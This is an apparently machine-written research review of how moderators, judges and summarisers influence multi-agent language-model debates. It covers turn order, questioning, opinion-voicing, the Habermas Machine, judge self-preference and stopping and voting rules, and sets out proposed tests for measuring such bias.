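The first two rows contain the same 80 solutions. On average, the right answer won 91% of the time when the right solutions came last and 2% when the wrong ones did. In the earlier model, a moderator that only chose the order would have a $\beta$ of about 0.89, far more than the Yale moderators had with a prepared speech. If it were right on 70% of such questions and always put its own answer last, the debate would get about 64% right, slightly worse than asking the moderator alone. The debaters' arguments would have made almost no difference.

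This evidence comes from only three questions and one small model from 2024, and real debates don't involve 80 solutions. But the last row has only four solutions, two right and two wrong, and on two of the three questions the wrong solution at the end still prevailed in at least 80% of runs. A mistake did far less harm with the newer models in *When Order Matters*. A moderator that mistook the weaker model for the stronger one and let it speak first would have lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

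Zhang and colleagues warn that developers could secretly bias a debate by giving preferred agents the influential positions. They suggest rotating the agents' roles and gradually reducing the weight given to agents in key positions. A more direct check is to repeat a round with the order reversed. If the answer changes, the order decided it, whether or not the moderator intended that. Choosing the order at random would also prevent a moderator from using it to favour its own view, but can lower accuracy when some debaters know much more than others. On Wang and colleagues' discharge task, a random order was about 13 points less accurate than a set one.

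## Asking questions, voicing a view and summarising

A moderator that asks questions, states an opinion or summarises writes part of the text the debaters base their answers on, unlike one that only sets the turns. A question may bring out a fact nobody had mentioned, the opinion may be right, and a summary may make a long exchange easier to follow. All three also bring the moderator's own beliefs into the debate, sometimes without any intention to steer it.

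### Asking questions

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared judges who could question the debaters with judges who could only read the debate. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023, defended different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The debaters had the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which a program checked against the original. In the silent version, the judge read the transcript after three rounds. In the interactive version, the judge could also write a question or comment between rounds, which both debaters saw.

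The 21 human judges were about 88% accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, compared with 60% for people who saw no debate. Khan and colleagues were surprised that asking questions did not improve accuracy, because a judge who can ask should be able to direct the debate to whatever is still unclear. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It collected 953 judgements across four conditions, roughly 240 in each, so if the judgements are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about six points either way.

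On a larger set of 400 questions, with language models as judges, accuracy fell when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters, and none of the models that then judged the transcripts benefited. Most of those judges were reading answers to another model's questions, which may not have been the ones they needed to ask. But that can't explain why GPT-4-Turbo didn't benefit as a judge, since it had asked the questions itself.

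*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of question with human judges, all of whom could ask questions themselves. It compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The intervals below are calculated from the published accuracies and sample sizes.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
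|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 79–90% |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 65–83% |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 69–87% |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 71–89% |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is significant (p = 0.04), but it measures the value of an opponent, not of questions. The consultancies do show how well judges perform when they can ask questions but hear no opponent. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 13 of the 25 consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. GPT-4 was much less effective at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because their questions exposed obvious falsehoods.

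Questions may have added so little to debate because an opponent who has read the story already has reason to raise the awkward points, and knows better than the judge where to look. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the most common cause of wrong judgements was that the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of the errors. A judge who hasn't read the story can't ask for a passage they don't know exists.

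Questions can introduce bias by revealing what the questioner thinks. Michael and colleagues' judges also had to state their probability for each answer in every round, and the debaters could see it. Debaters were scored on the judge's final probability, so a dishonest debater had a reason to change the judge's beliefs and could see which ones to target. In 7 of the 24 human debates that ended in a mistake, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. The study had no comparison group of silent judges, so we can't tell how many of those mistakes the visible probabilities caused.

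Two details in Khan and colleagues' appendix suggest that judges' messages reveal their views. Before training a model on Michael and colleagues' transcripts, Khan and colleagues removed the judge's last message, because judges often used it to say which answer they were leaning towards. They also found that GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was better calibrated on transcripts that contained a human judge's messages, which they think is probably because the model could read those messages. The debaters in these transcripts had fixed sides, but in ordinary multi-agent debate they can adopt the judge's view, so a leading question could change their answers as well as their tactics.

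Debaters can also influence the moderator. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which analyses a person questioning a single model, points out that the model's answers can affect which questions come next. Any guarantee about the result therefore has to hold for every way the conversation could go. In a debate, a persuasive debater may steer the moderator towards questions that favour its side without the moderator detecting it.

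Better models may well ask better questions than GPT-4-Turbo did, but recent results on judged debate don't settle this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate made people 6.9% more accurate about COVID-19 claims, while consultancy made them slightly less accurate. These figures compare judges before and after an exchange, so they don't separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of reading the exchange.

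An experimenter can check a moderator's questions for bias by showing only the questions to another model and having it guess which answer the moderator favours. If the guesses are better than chance, the debaters could probably guess too. The experimenter can then restart the debate from the same first round, once with no questions and once with questions from a moderator told to favour the opposite answer. If the final votes follow the answer the questions favour, that would show that the moderator is influencing the votes as well as gathering information.

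### Voicing a view

The Yale students who heard a scripted opinion from their moderator moved towards it, and language models could respond in the same way. How much this helps or harms depends on how much weight they give the moderator. In Choi, Zhu and Li's model of debate, the example with three debaters who were each right 60% of the time treated the moderator's answer as one more vote. Suppose the debaters count it three times instead. If the moderator is right with probability $q$, the expected new belief in the right answer is

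$$\frac{3 + 1.8 + 3q}{11}.$$

Deference increases the effect of the moderator's accuracy on the average belief. A moderator that is right 90% of the time now raises the average to 68.2%, compared with 63.3% when its answer counted once. One that is right 40% of the time lowers it to 54.5%, compared with 57.8%.

There is little direct evidence on model moderators that state an opinion to debaters. The closest large experiment studied influence in the opposite direction, from debaters to a neutral agent. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 2,500 debates on basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and equal-pay laws. Debaters argued for or against a proposal. After each of three turns, a neutral agent running on GPT-4o summarised the discussion and picked the most persuasive debater that it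 agreed with.

The main experiment used four pairs of models from 2023 and 2024, each with a larger and a smaller model, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. The table averages the published results over debates where a side argued for the proposal and debates where it argued against it, so any leaning the neutral agent has largely cancels out.

| Debate | Side counted | Share of the neutral agent's choices |
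|---|---|---|
| One larger model against one smaller | Larger | 67% |
| One larger model against two smaller | Larger | 62% |
| Two larger models against one smaller | Larger | 79% |
| Two against one, all the same model | The two | 62% and 65% |

One debater on a larger model swayed the neutral agent more than two debaters on a smaller one. Giving the smaller side a second debater reduced the larger model's share of the agent's choices by only five points. But much of the advantage comes from one pair of models. In one-against-one debates, Qwen2.5-7B won about 83% of choices against Qwen2.5-3B, while the larger model in the other three pairs won between 57% and 63%. Choi, Kim and colleagues suggest that the smallest models argued too badly to convince the agent.

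In this study, a debater swayed the agent in the moderator's role. The reverse, that a moderator on a strong model would sway weaker debaters, is an inference. It is plausible if the larger models won by arguing better, because they could presumably argue as well from the moderator's position. But the neutral agent had no side to defend, whereas the debaters had instructions never to waver. Some debaters gave in anyway, including some on the smaller model. In one immigration debate, the smaller model conceded "complete agreement" after its opponent's second speech. None of the five topics has a known right answer, so the experiment can't show whether following the larger model was a mistake.

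The study does show that a moderator labelled neutral can still favour one side. Before the debates, Choi, Kim and colleagues gave the neutral agent a short statement from each side and asked which was more persuasive. It chose the supporters of equal-pay legislation 80% of the time and the opponents 1% of the time. For basic income, the figures were 65% and 1%. On the death penalty, it chose the supporters 7% of the time and the opponents 38%, and otherwise declined to choose.

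The neutral agent's leaning may be partly a response to how confidently each side put its case. The statement against relaxed immigration rules included a concession that immigration can be beneficial, and its only warning was of "temporary adjustment issues in certain areas". In a later check of the main results, the statements against basic income, equal-pay laws and cuts to elite education were similarly hedged, but the one against the death penalty was a firm call for abolition. This explanation assumes the first test used the same statements.

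A direct test for moderator bias could first record which side the model moderator favours when both are worded equally strongly, then reuse the Yale experiment's comparison with a neutral moderator. If the moderator biases the debate, debaters should move further towards the side it favours than they do under the neutral moderator, even on questions where that side is wrong. Having a small model write some of the moderator's statements and a large model write others would show whether the debaters respond to the quality of the argument or to the moderator's position.

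### Summarising

If debaters read a summary instead of each other's messages, as they did under Wang and colleagues' instructor, whoever writes it decides which arguments stay in the debate. Debaters can't be persuaded by an argument the summary leaves out or correct one it misstates.

Even a summariser with no opinion will favour majority arguments when it shortens the text, unless it deliberately compensates. Suppose it keeps the argument of any given message 80% of the time. An argument that only one debater makes, and that nobody repeats, has only a 51% chance of surviving three rounds of summarising. An argument that three debaters make independently has less than a 1% chance of dropping out of the first summary.

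Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It drafts statements on political questions for small groups of people who never talk to each other directly. The system has two parts, both versions of the language model Chinchilla with further training. One writes statements, and the other predicts how each participant would rank them.

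1. Each participant, usually one of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. The second model predicts each participant's ranking of the drafts from that participant's opinion. A voting rule combines the rankings, with equal weight for everyone. Near-identical drafts can't split the vote under this rule.
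4. The participants rank the best drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants rank these and choose between the first winner and the revised one.

A draft in this design has to win a simulated election and then a real one, so the summariser can't simply impose the one it prefers, but it still writes all the candidates.

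### How well the Habermas Machine represented people

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and had one member of each write the group's statement. These mediators were trained and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. A statistical model that accounts for repeated measurements estimates the machine's chance of being preferred at 57.5% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 61.4%).

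That is a modest advantage over people who weren't professional mediators, and the comparison didn't include the stage with criticisms. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to 105, though participants still agreed with them more after an adjustment for length. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election contributed most to the participants' approval. A moderator that writes a single summary from a prompt has no such election, so we can't infer much from the result about how well it would do.

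A separate panel rated the statements on nine qualities. It judged the machine's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion (p = 0.028), but this is weak evidence because it was one of nine comparisons. The panel's ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements were fair summaries or included the minority's view.

To measure the minority's weight more directly, Tessler and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers and placed it on a line running from disagreement to agreement. They then modelled the group statement's position as a weighted average,

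$$s = w\,s_{\text{minority}} + (1-w)\,s_{\text{majority}}.$$

A minority is represented proportionally when its weight $w$ in the statement equals its share of the group. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, this moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, a little closer to the middle, probably because the first statement leaned towards the majority and the minority objected.

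Participants preferred the revised statements in about two thirds of cases. They also preferred them to new statements written without the criticisms, so giving the minority extra weight didn't reduce general approval. But a text's position on this line explains only 41% of the variation in people's stated positions, and it doesn't show which reasons were kept. A vague statement and one that sets out both sides carefully could fall at the same point on the line.

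### Looking for the summariser's own opinion

The discussions widened the gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed with a proposal by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. In the comparison with human mediators, opinions also converged when the human's statement won, so having a common statement may matter more than having a machine write it.

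The majority grew more often than the minority, in 29–32% of discussions compared with 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues found no relationship between the share of statements on the majority's side and the movement towards the majority (p = 0.37), which gives no sign that people moved because they had read too many such statements.

Tessler and colleagues ran a second test on a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions. On five of them, there was some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. If a political slant in the language model had caused this, people should have moved further towards agreement in groups whose statements leaned further that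 way. The estimated relationship was positive but not significant (p = 0.15), and the team concluded that the evidence was against bias as the cause.

The test leaves more room for bias than this suggests. The confidence interval extends from just below zero to more than twice the estimate, so a real effect could have gone undetected. The test also depends on differences between statements. Every group had the same mediator, and a slant shared by all the statements would be as hard to detect as an opinion shared by all 41 leaders in São Tomé. A statement can also influence people through the reasons it includes, even if its overall position is exactly in the middle.

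Critics have mostly accepted the results and questioned the goal. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. The review *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two other criticisms. Volpe (2025) objects that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of deliberation, and Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

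In debates between models too, a summariser trained to win approval may favour statements that everyone can accept, even if it has no opinion on the question. If the question has a right answer, the most acceptable statement may be wrong.

Tessler and colleagues answer the objection about consensus by arguing that a group statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. In their 2026 paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues are more explicit about where unfairness can enter. The drafts may not cover the group's range of views, because the original system's only safeguard was to exclude exact duplicates. The predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The voting rule can also favour some people over others, although it is visible and easy to change. The researchers propose letting participants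 see and correct the predictions made about them, and call for continued monitoring.

A mirrored test would be a more sensitive check on the summariser. The experimenter gives it three opinions for a proposal and two against, then two for and three against, with arguments of matching quality. An impartial summariser gives the minority the same weight both times. An average weight of 0.29 can't establish this, because a system that favoured agreement might give minorities a weight of 0.39 when they support the proposal and 0.19 when they oppose it. For a debate between models, the experimenter can also run the next round twice, once from the moderator's summary and once from the full transcript. If the summary moves debaters towards the answer the moderator gave before the debate, including when that answer is wrong, the moderator's opinion is influencing the debate through what the summary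 includes and omits.

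## Ending the debate and choosing the answer

A moderator that can end the debate and choose the answer doesn't have to persuade the debaters. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, released in 2023 and published in 2024) gave both powers to a single prompted judge.

Two debaters speak in a fixed order. The first proposes an answer, and the second has instructions to disagree. After each round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced the correct solution, and if so, the debate ends. If three rounds pass without the judge finding a correct solution, the judge extracts an answer from the whole transcript.

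One of the questions is how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The second debater objected to the obvious answer, three, because travelling around the larger circle adds one more turn. The judge agreed, and the debate ended with the correct answer, four.

In the formal description, the judge's ruling after each round is a yes or no. But the judge's prompt includes the instruction to "evaluate both sides' answers and decide which one is correct", so the debate ends when a debater offers an answer that the judge accepts as correct. The judge can therefore also influence the result by continuing the debate. Suppose the judge accepts only one answer, which is wrong, and the debaters offer it in 30% of rounds. With one round, the chance that the judge accepts it is 30%. With up to three independent rounds, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³,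 or about 66%. If the judge accepts only the right answer, extra rounds raise the chance of a correct result in the same way.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Liang and colleagues used the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, along with the small open model Vicuna. All of these models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

On 200 arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, GPT-3.5 alone got 26.0% right. A vote among several of its answers got 29.5%, and a debate with a judge got 37.0%. GPT-4 alone got 51.0%. The 7.5-point gap between debate and voting could be chance, since its standard error is about five points if we treat the two results as independent.

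The system also translated ambiguous Chinese sentences into English, and professional translators rated the results from 1 to 5. Swapping the models in each role gave these average ratings.

| | Vicuna-13B as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B as debaters | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| GPT-3.5 as debaters | 3.47 | 3.69 |

Better debaters raised the rating by 0.27 to 0.44 points, and a better judge raised it by 0.05 to 0.22. This makes sense if the judge mostly picks between the debaters' translations, because a good judge can't do much when both are bad. The judge matters more when one debater is guaranteed to have the right answer, as in *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication*, where a larger moderator was right 13 percentage points more often.

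Letting the judge decide when to stop worked better than fixing the number of rounds. When Liang and colleagues forced the judge to extract an answer after a set round, an automatic measure of translation quality was highest after the first round and lower after later ones. The judge that chose its own stopping point scored higher than any of these. It usually stopped after one round and continued longer on sentences that were harder to translate. But the forced judge also extracted an answer instead of ruling on whether the debate had produced one, which may account for part of the difference.

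### Does a judge favour its own model?

Liang and colleagues also counted which debater's answer the judge chose in 200 debates for each combination of models.

| Judge | First speaker | Second speaker | First speaker won | Second speaker won | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
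| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

With GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 136 to 52 when it spoke second and by 120 to 77 when it spoke first. The paper concludes that the judge prefers the side that runs on its own model, and recommends using either one model for every role or a judge whose model differs from those of all the debaters.

The counts don't support that conclusion, because GPT-4 was also the better model. It was right on 51% of the arithmetic puzzles, while GPT-3.5 was right on 26%. If their errors were independent, only GPT-4 would be right on 38% of the puzzles and only GPT-3.5 on 13%. A perfect judge would then side with GPT-4 on 75% of the puzzles that exactly one of them got right. GPT-4 won 66% of the mixed debates that had a winner.

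An experimenter can separate favouritism from quality by keeping the transcripts fixed and changing the judge. If judges from other companies also gave GPT-4 about 66% of the wins, there would be no sign of favouritism. GPT-3.5 alone would be a poor comparison, since it might favour its own side or fail to recognise a better answer. The experimenter would need either several outside judges or an answer key.

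*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simpler comparison can mislead. Four families of open models from 2024 or earlier each judged every pair of answers in both orders. The Qwen judge gave answers from its own family 16 points more support than answers from other families, while the Yi judge gave its own family no more support than the rest. Qwen therefore looked heavily biased and Yi looked impartial on that comparison.

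But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Across all four families, an answer gained an average of 6.7 points when the judge came from its own family (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

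Familiarity may be part of the reason. The judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word fragment in their own family's answers as in other answers, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove familiarity is the cause.

### What remains after controlling for quality

A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't solve the question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this on questions that the judge answered wrongly and a rival answered correctly. They measured how strongly the judge preferred its own wrong answer to the right one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

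On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 35.2%, so it barely favoured its own. Llama-3.3-70B showed a clear preference, giving its own wrong answers 65.4% and those of other models about 42%. GPT-4 showed the opposite preference when it judged news summaries from one of two collections, giving its own inferior summaries 49% of its vote and other models' inferior summaries 67%.

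Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction, over 37,448 comparisons. Most of the models dated from 2024 or earlier. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had already tried to control for quality by measuring self-preference as the gap between a judge's score for its own answer and an independent "gold" judgement of that answer. When Roytburg and colleagues reran this procedure on general instructions, their correction still removed 79% of the effect on average.

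Evidence from newer models is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers with their authorship hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges did this, including some whose answers were among the weakest. In simulated conversations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

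This comparison controls for the quality of the answer but not for the judge's beliefs. A model that favors a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it and then give a high rank to any answer that recommends it, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by limiting the comparison to other models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and their results hardly changed. The doctors' questions in Ansari and colleagues' study are more open-ended, so shared beliefs may matter more there.

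Under either explanation, a debate's verdict follows what the judge would have said anyway, and the debaters' arguments matter less. Using one model for every role, as Liang and colleagues suggest, prevents the judge from favouring a debater because of its model, but the judge can still favour whichever debater gives the answer the judge would have given.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 items from a shared list of 200 story elements, such as events and characters, and then rated all the selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but two models gave nearly every selection similar scores. Without those two, and after adjusting for selection quality and how strictly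 each model rated, the models' preference for their own selections was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

Other studies found a small effect or none. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human ratings of the same answers and found no significant preference for a judge's own model family. In *Re-Search* (2026), three judges each rated their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, but every judge ranked GPT-5.4 first, and the Qwen judge ranked its own family last.

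Some current models show self-preference, but it varies with the task and is much smaller than it appears from simple win counts. It is most likely to change a verdict when the debaters' answers are close in quality or when the judge can't check them.

Researchers have tested four kinds of remedy, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025 such as Qwen2.5-32B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. We can't tell from their figures how much each remedy would help a current judge.

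### Hiding who wrote which answer

Removing names from the transcript takes almost no effort. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested this on debaters rather than judges. A debater's prompt normally labels one answer as the debater's own and the others as coming from other agents. The researchers removed these labels, so the prompt no longer identified which answer was the debater's.

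Their theory extends the model from *Debate or Vote* by letting a debater add a different amount to an answer's weight, $w_{\text{own}}$ or $w_{\text{peer}}$, depending on whose answer it is. Suppose a debater disagrees with the one other debater it reads, and let $\alpha_{\text{own}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ be its existing weights for the two answers. If $S$ is its total weight after reading, then

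$$P(\text{switch}) - P(\text{keep}) = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{S}.$$

The first bracket reflects what the debater believed before reading, and the second reflects the labels. Without labels, the second bracket is zero. The first also averages to zero because the debaters are copies of one model, so debaters should switch about as often as they keep their answer.

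Qwen2.5-32B behaved almost exactly like this on medical questions from MMLU. With labels, it switched to the other debater's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, it switched in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%. Labels made debaters defer to others in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions were Mistral-7B, which kept its own answers more often when it could recognise them.

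Hiding the labels did more good than harm. Qwen2.5-32B switched from a right answer to a wrong one 64.3% less often, and from a wrong answer to a right one only 14.9% less often. If every disagreement was between a right answer and a wrong one, the published rates imply that debaters abandoned a right answer 68% of the time with labels and 24% without, and corrected a wrong answer 92% of the time with labels and 78% without. After one round, about 62% of the debaters who disagreed would have the right answer with labels, and 77% without. This estimate is rough because some disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, and it doesn't show how much the final vote improved.

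Hiding authorship is likely to help less with a judge. Ansari and colleagues' judges preferred their own answers even without seeing names, and revealing the names slightly weakened the preference, by 0.094 positions. But labels had a large effect in Chae and colleagues' experiment, where judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on the seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true.

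The two experiments used different labels, which may explain the conflict. Ansari and colleagues gave the names of the models, which a judge may not connect with itself, whereas Chae and colleagues told the judge that a selection was its own. A judge's prompt should at least avoid labels of that kind, though without them the judge can't give extra weight to a debater known to be more reliable.

### Several judges, or a judge of judges

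*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of adding judges. In one, a judge compares two answers, a critic challenges its verdict, and the judge decides again. In the other, several judges give verdicts independently, and a "meta-judge" selects one of those verdicts or writes its own. The paper measures four biases by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict and counting how often the verdict stays the same.

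The meta-judge read verdicts from four models and then wrote its own. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the critic and the meta-judge, the share of unchanged verdicts on 480 pairs of answers was as follows.

| Bias | What the researchers changed | One judge | After one round with a critic | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Swapped the order of the answers | 82.1% | 71.5% | 82.5% |
| Length | Made one answer longer | 74.6% | 68.7% | 76.5% |
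| Bandwagon | Said that most people prefer one answer | 74.8% | 72.1% | 73.3% |
| Reasoning | Told the judge to reason about the task first | 88.3% | 75.8% | 87.3% |

Debate with a critic made verdicts less stable for every pairing of models, and two more rounds did not restore their stability. Over all the combinations, the meta-judge was significantly less consistent than a single judge, but usually by no more than 2%. Larger groups of judges reduced position bias. On a second benchmark, for example, swapping the order of the answers left GPT-4o-mini's verdict unchanged 79.3% of the time when it judged alone and 85.4% of the time when it wrote its own verdict after reading those of four models.

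These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. A judge that always prefers the worse answer would score 100%. The critic was also encouraged to disagree, and a verdict is more likely to change by chance in a longer exchange, so part of the drop may be random variation rather than bias. Comparing the results with repeated runs on an unchanged prompt would separate the two.

A critic free of position bias had the opposite effect. Ma and colleagues used a model altered internally so that the order of the answers does not affect it. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped 83.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% when it judged alone and 64.8% with an ordinary copy of itself as critic. This fits the theory that an exchange helps only if a participant contributes better information. The altered model made little difference as one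 of several judges advising a meta-judge, apparently because the meta-judge did not identify its verdicts as more reliable.

The benefit of a panel also depends on how independent its members are. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging $n$ judges reduces random error only as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two. Awuni and colleagues cite a paper by Kohli (2026) with a similar figure in its title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

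The choice of judges can also change which candidate wins. In Awuni and colleagues' data, a panel with one judge from the same model family as a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of results, so some of the disagreement would arise from any change in membership.

Position bias was a bigger problem than family. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of cases. If a judge has a steady preference and errs only at random, picking its preferred answer with probability $p$, its two verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. At least some of these judges were therefore systematically influenced by the order. Judging each pair in both orders cancels this bias, but it doubles the number of calls and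 leaves every reversed pair as a tie. A panel of four with a meta-judge needs at least five calls instead of one.

### Stopping when the verdicts settle

A statistical rule can decide when to stop a debate, so that a judge can't prolong it until someone gives the answer the judge favours. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a model debate evaluation questions, such as which of two answers is better, for up to ten rounds. The paper's stopping rule works on a whole set of questions at once.

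1. After each round, count how many of the seven copies are right on each question.
2. Fit a curve to the distribution of these counts. The curve is a mixture of two parts, because the copies tend to end up either all right or all wrong.
3. Find the largest vertical gap between the cumulative version of this curve and that of the previous round.
4. Stop when the gap has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

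The rule ended debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most 1.03 percentage points compared with running all ten rounds. In most cases it stopped after four to six rounds, saving about half of the computation.

But the rule counts correct answers, so it needs an answer key. In practice, an operator would have to use questions with known answers to choose the number of rounds, then hope that it suits new questions. The operator could also use the known questions to train the moderator. The rule also detects only that the answers have stopped changing, which happens just as readily when all seven copies are wrong.

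It also can't ensure that debate improves on an initial majority vote. Hu, Tan and colleagues prove that debate beats the vote under certain assumptions, including that at least one debater starts with the right idea. In their experiments with the full ten rounds, debate did better than the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, worse in 6 and equally well in 1. Debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on one benchmark from 77.8% to 81.8%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's on another from 81.8% to 74.0%.

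A simpler rule ends the debate as soon as all the debaters agree. It needs no answer key, and in *From Debate to Decision* (2026) it ended debates after only 1.36 to 1.81 rounds on average. By the last round, the debaters had agreed on 87.7% to 97.8% of questions, but some of those agreements were on a wrong answer, which the rule could not detect.

The study's alternative is conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set a plausibility threshold that the right answer should pass about 95% of the time. The system keeps every answer that passes and settles the question only when a single answer remains. This rule settled fewer questions than unanimity did but was right more often on those it settled. Some of that improvement is expected, because the rule leaves the hardest questions open and somebody then has to decide them. An operator may want that for high-stakes decisions.

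*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts a test that researchers use to stop clinical trials early. After each round, a judge scores how much the debaters agree, and the debate ends once the scores provide enough evidence of consensus. The stopping decision therefore depends on a judge again, and the method assumes that the judge's scores are reliable. Like the unanimity rule, it measures agreement, so it does not protect against a mistake that the debaters share.

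### Voting or consensus in place of a judge

The most direct way to keep a moderator's opinion out of the final answer is not to let the moderator choose it. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven rules by which debaters can choose the answer themselves. Under four of the rules, the debaters vote, and under the other three, they revise one shared answer until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agree. Each debate had three copies of Llama 3 in different expert roles, and the main results are for the 8B version.

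| Task | One model reasoning step by step | Voting, average | Consensus, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

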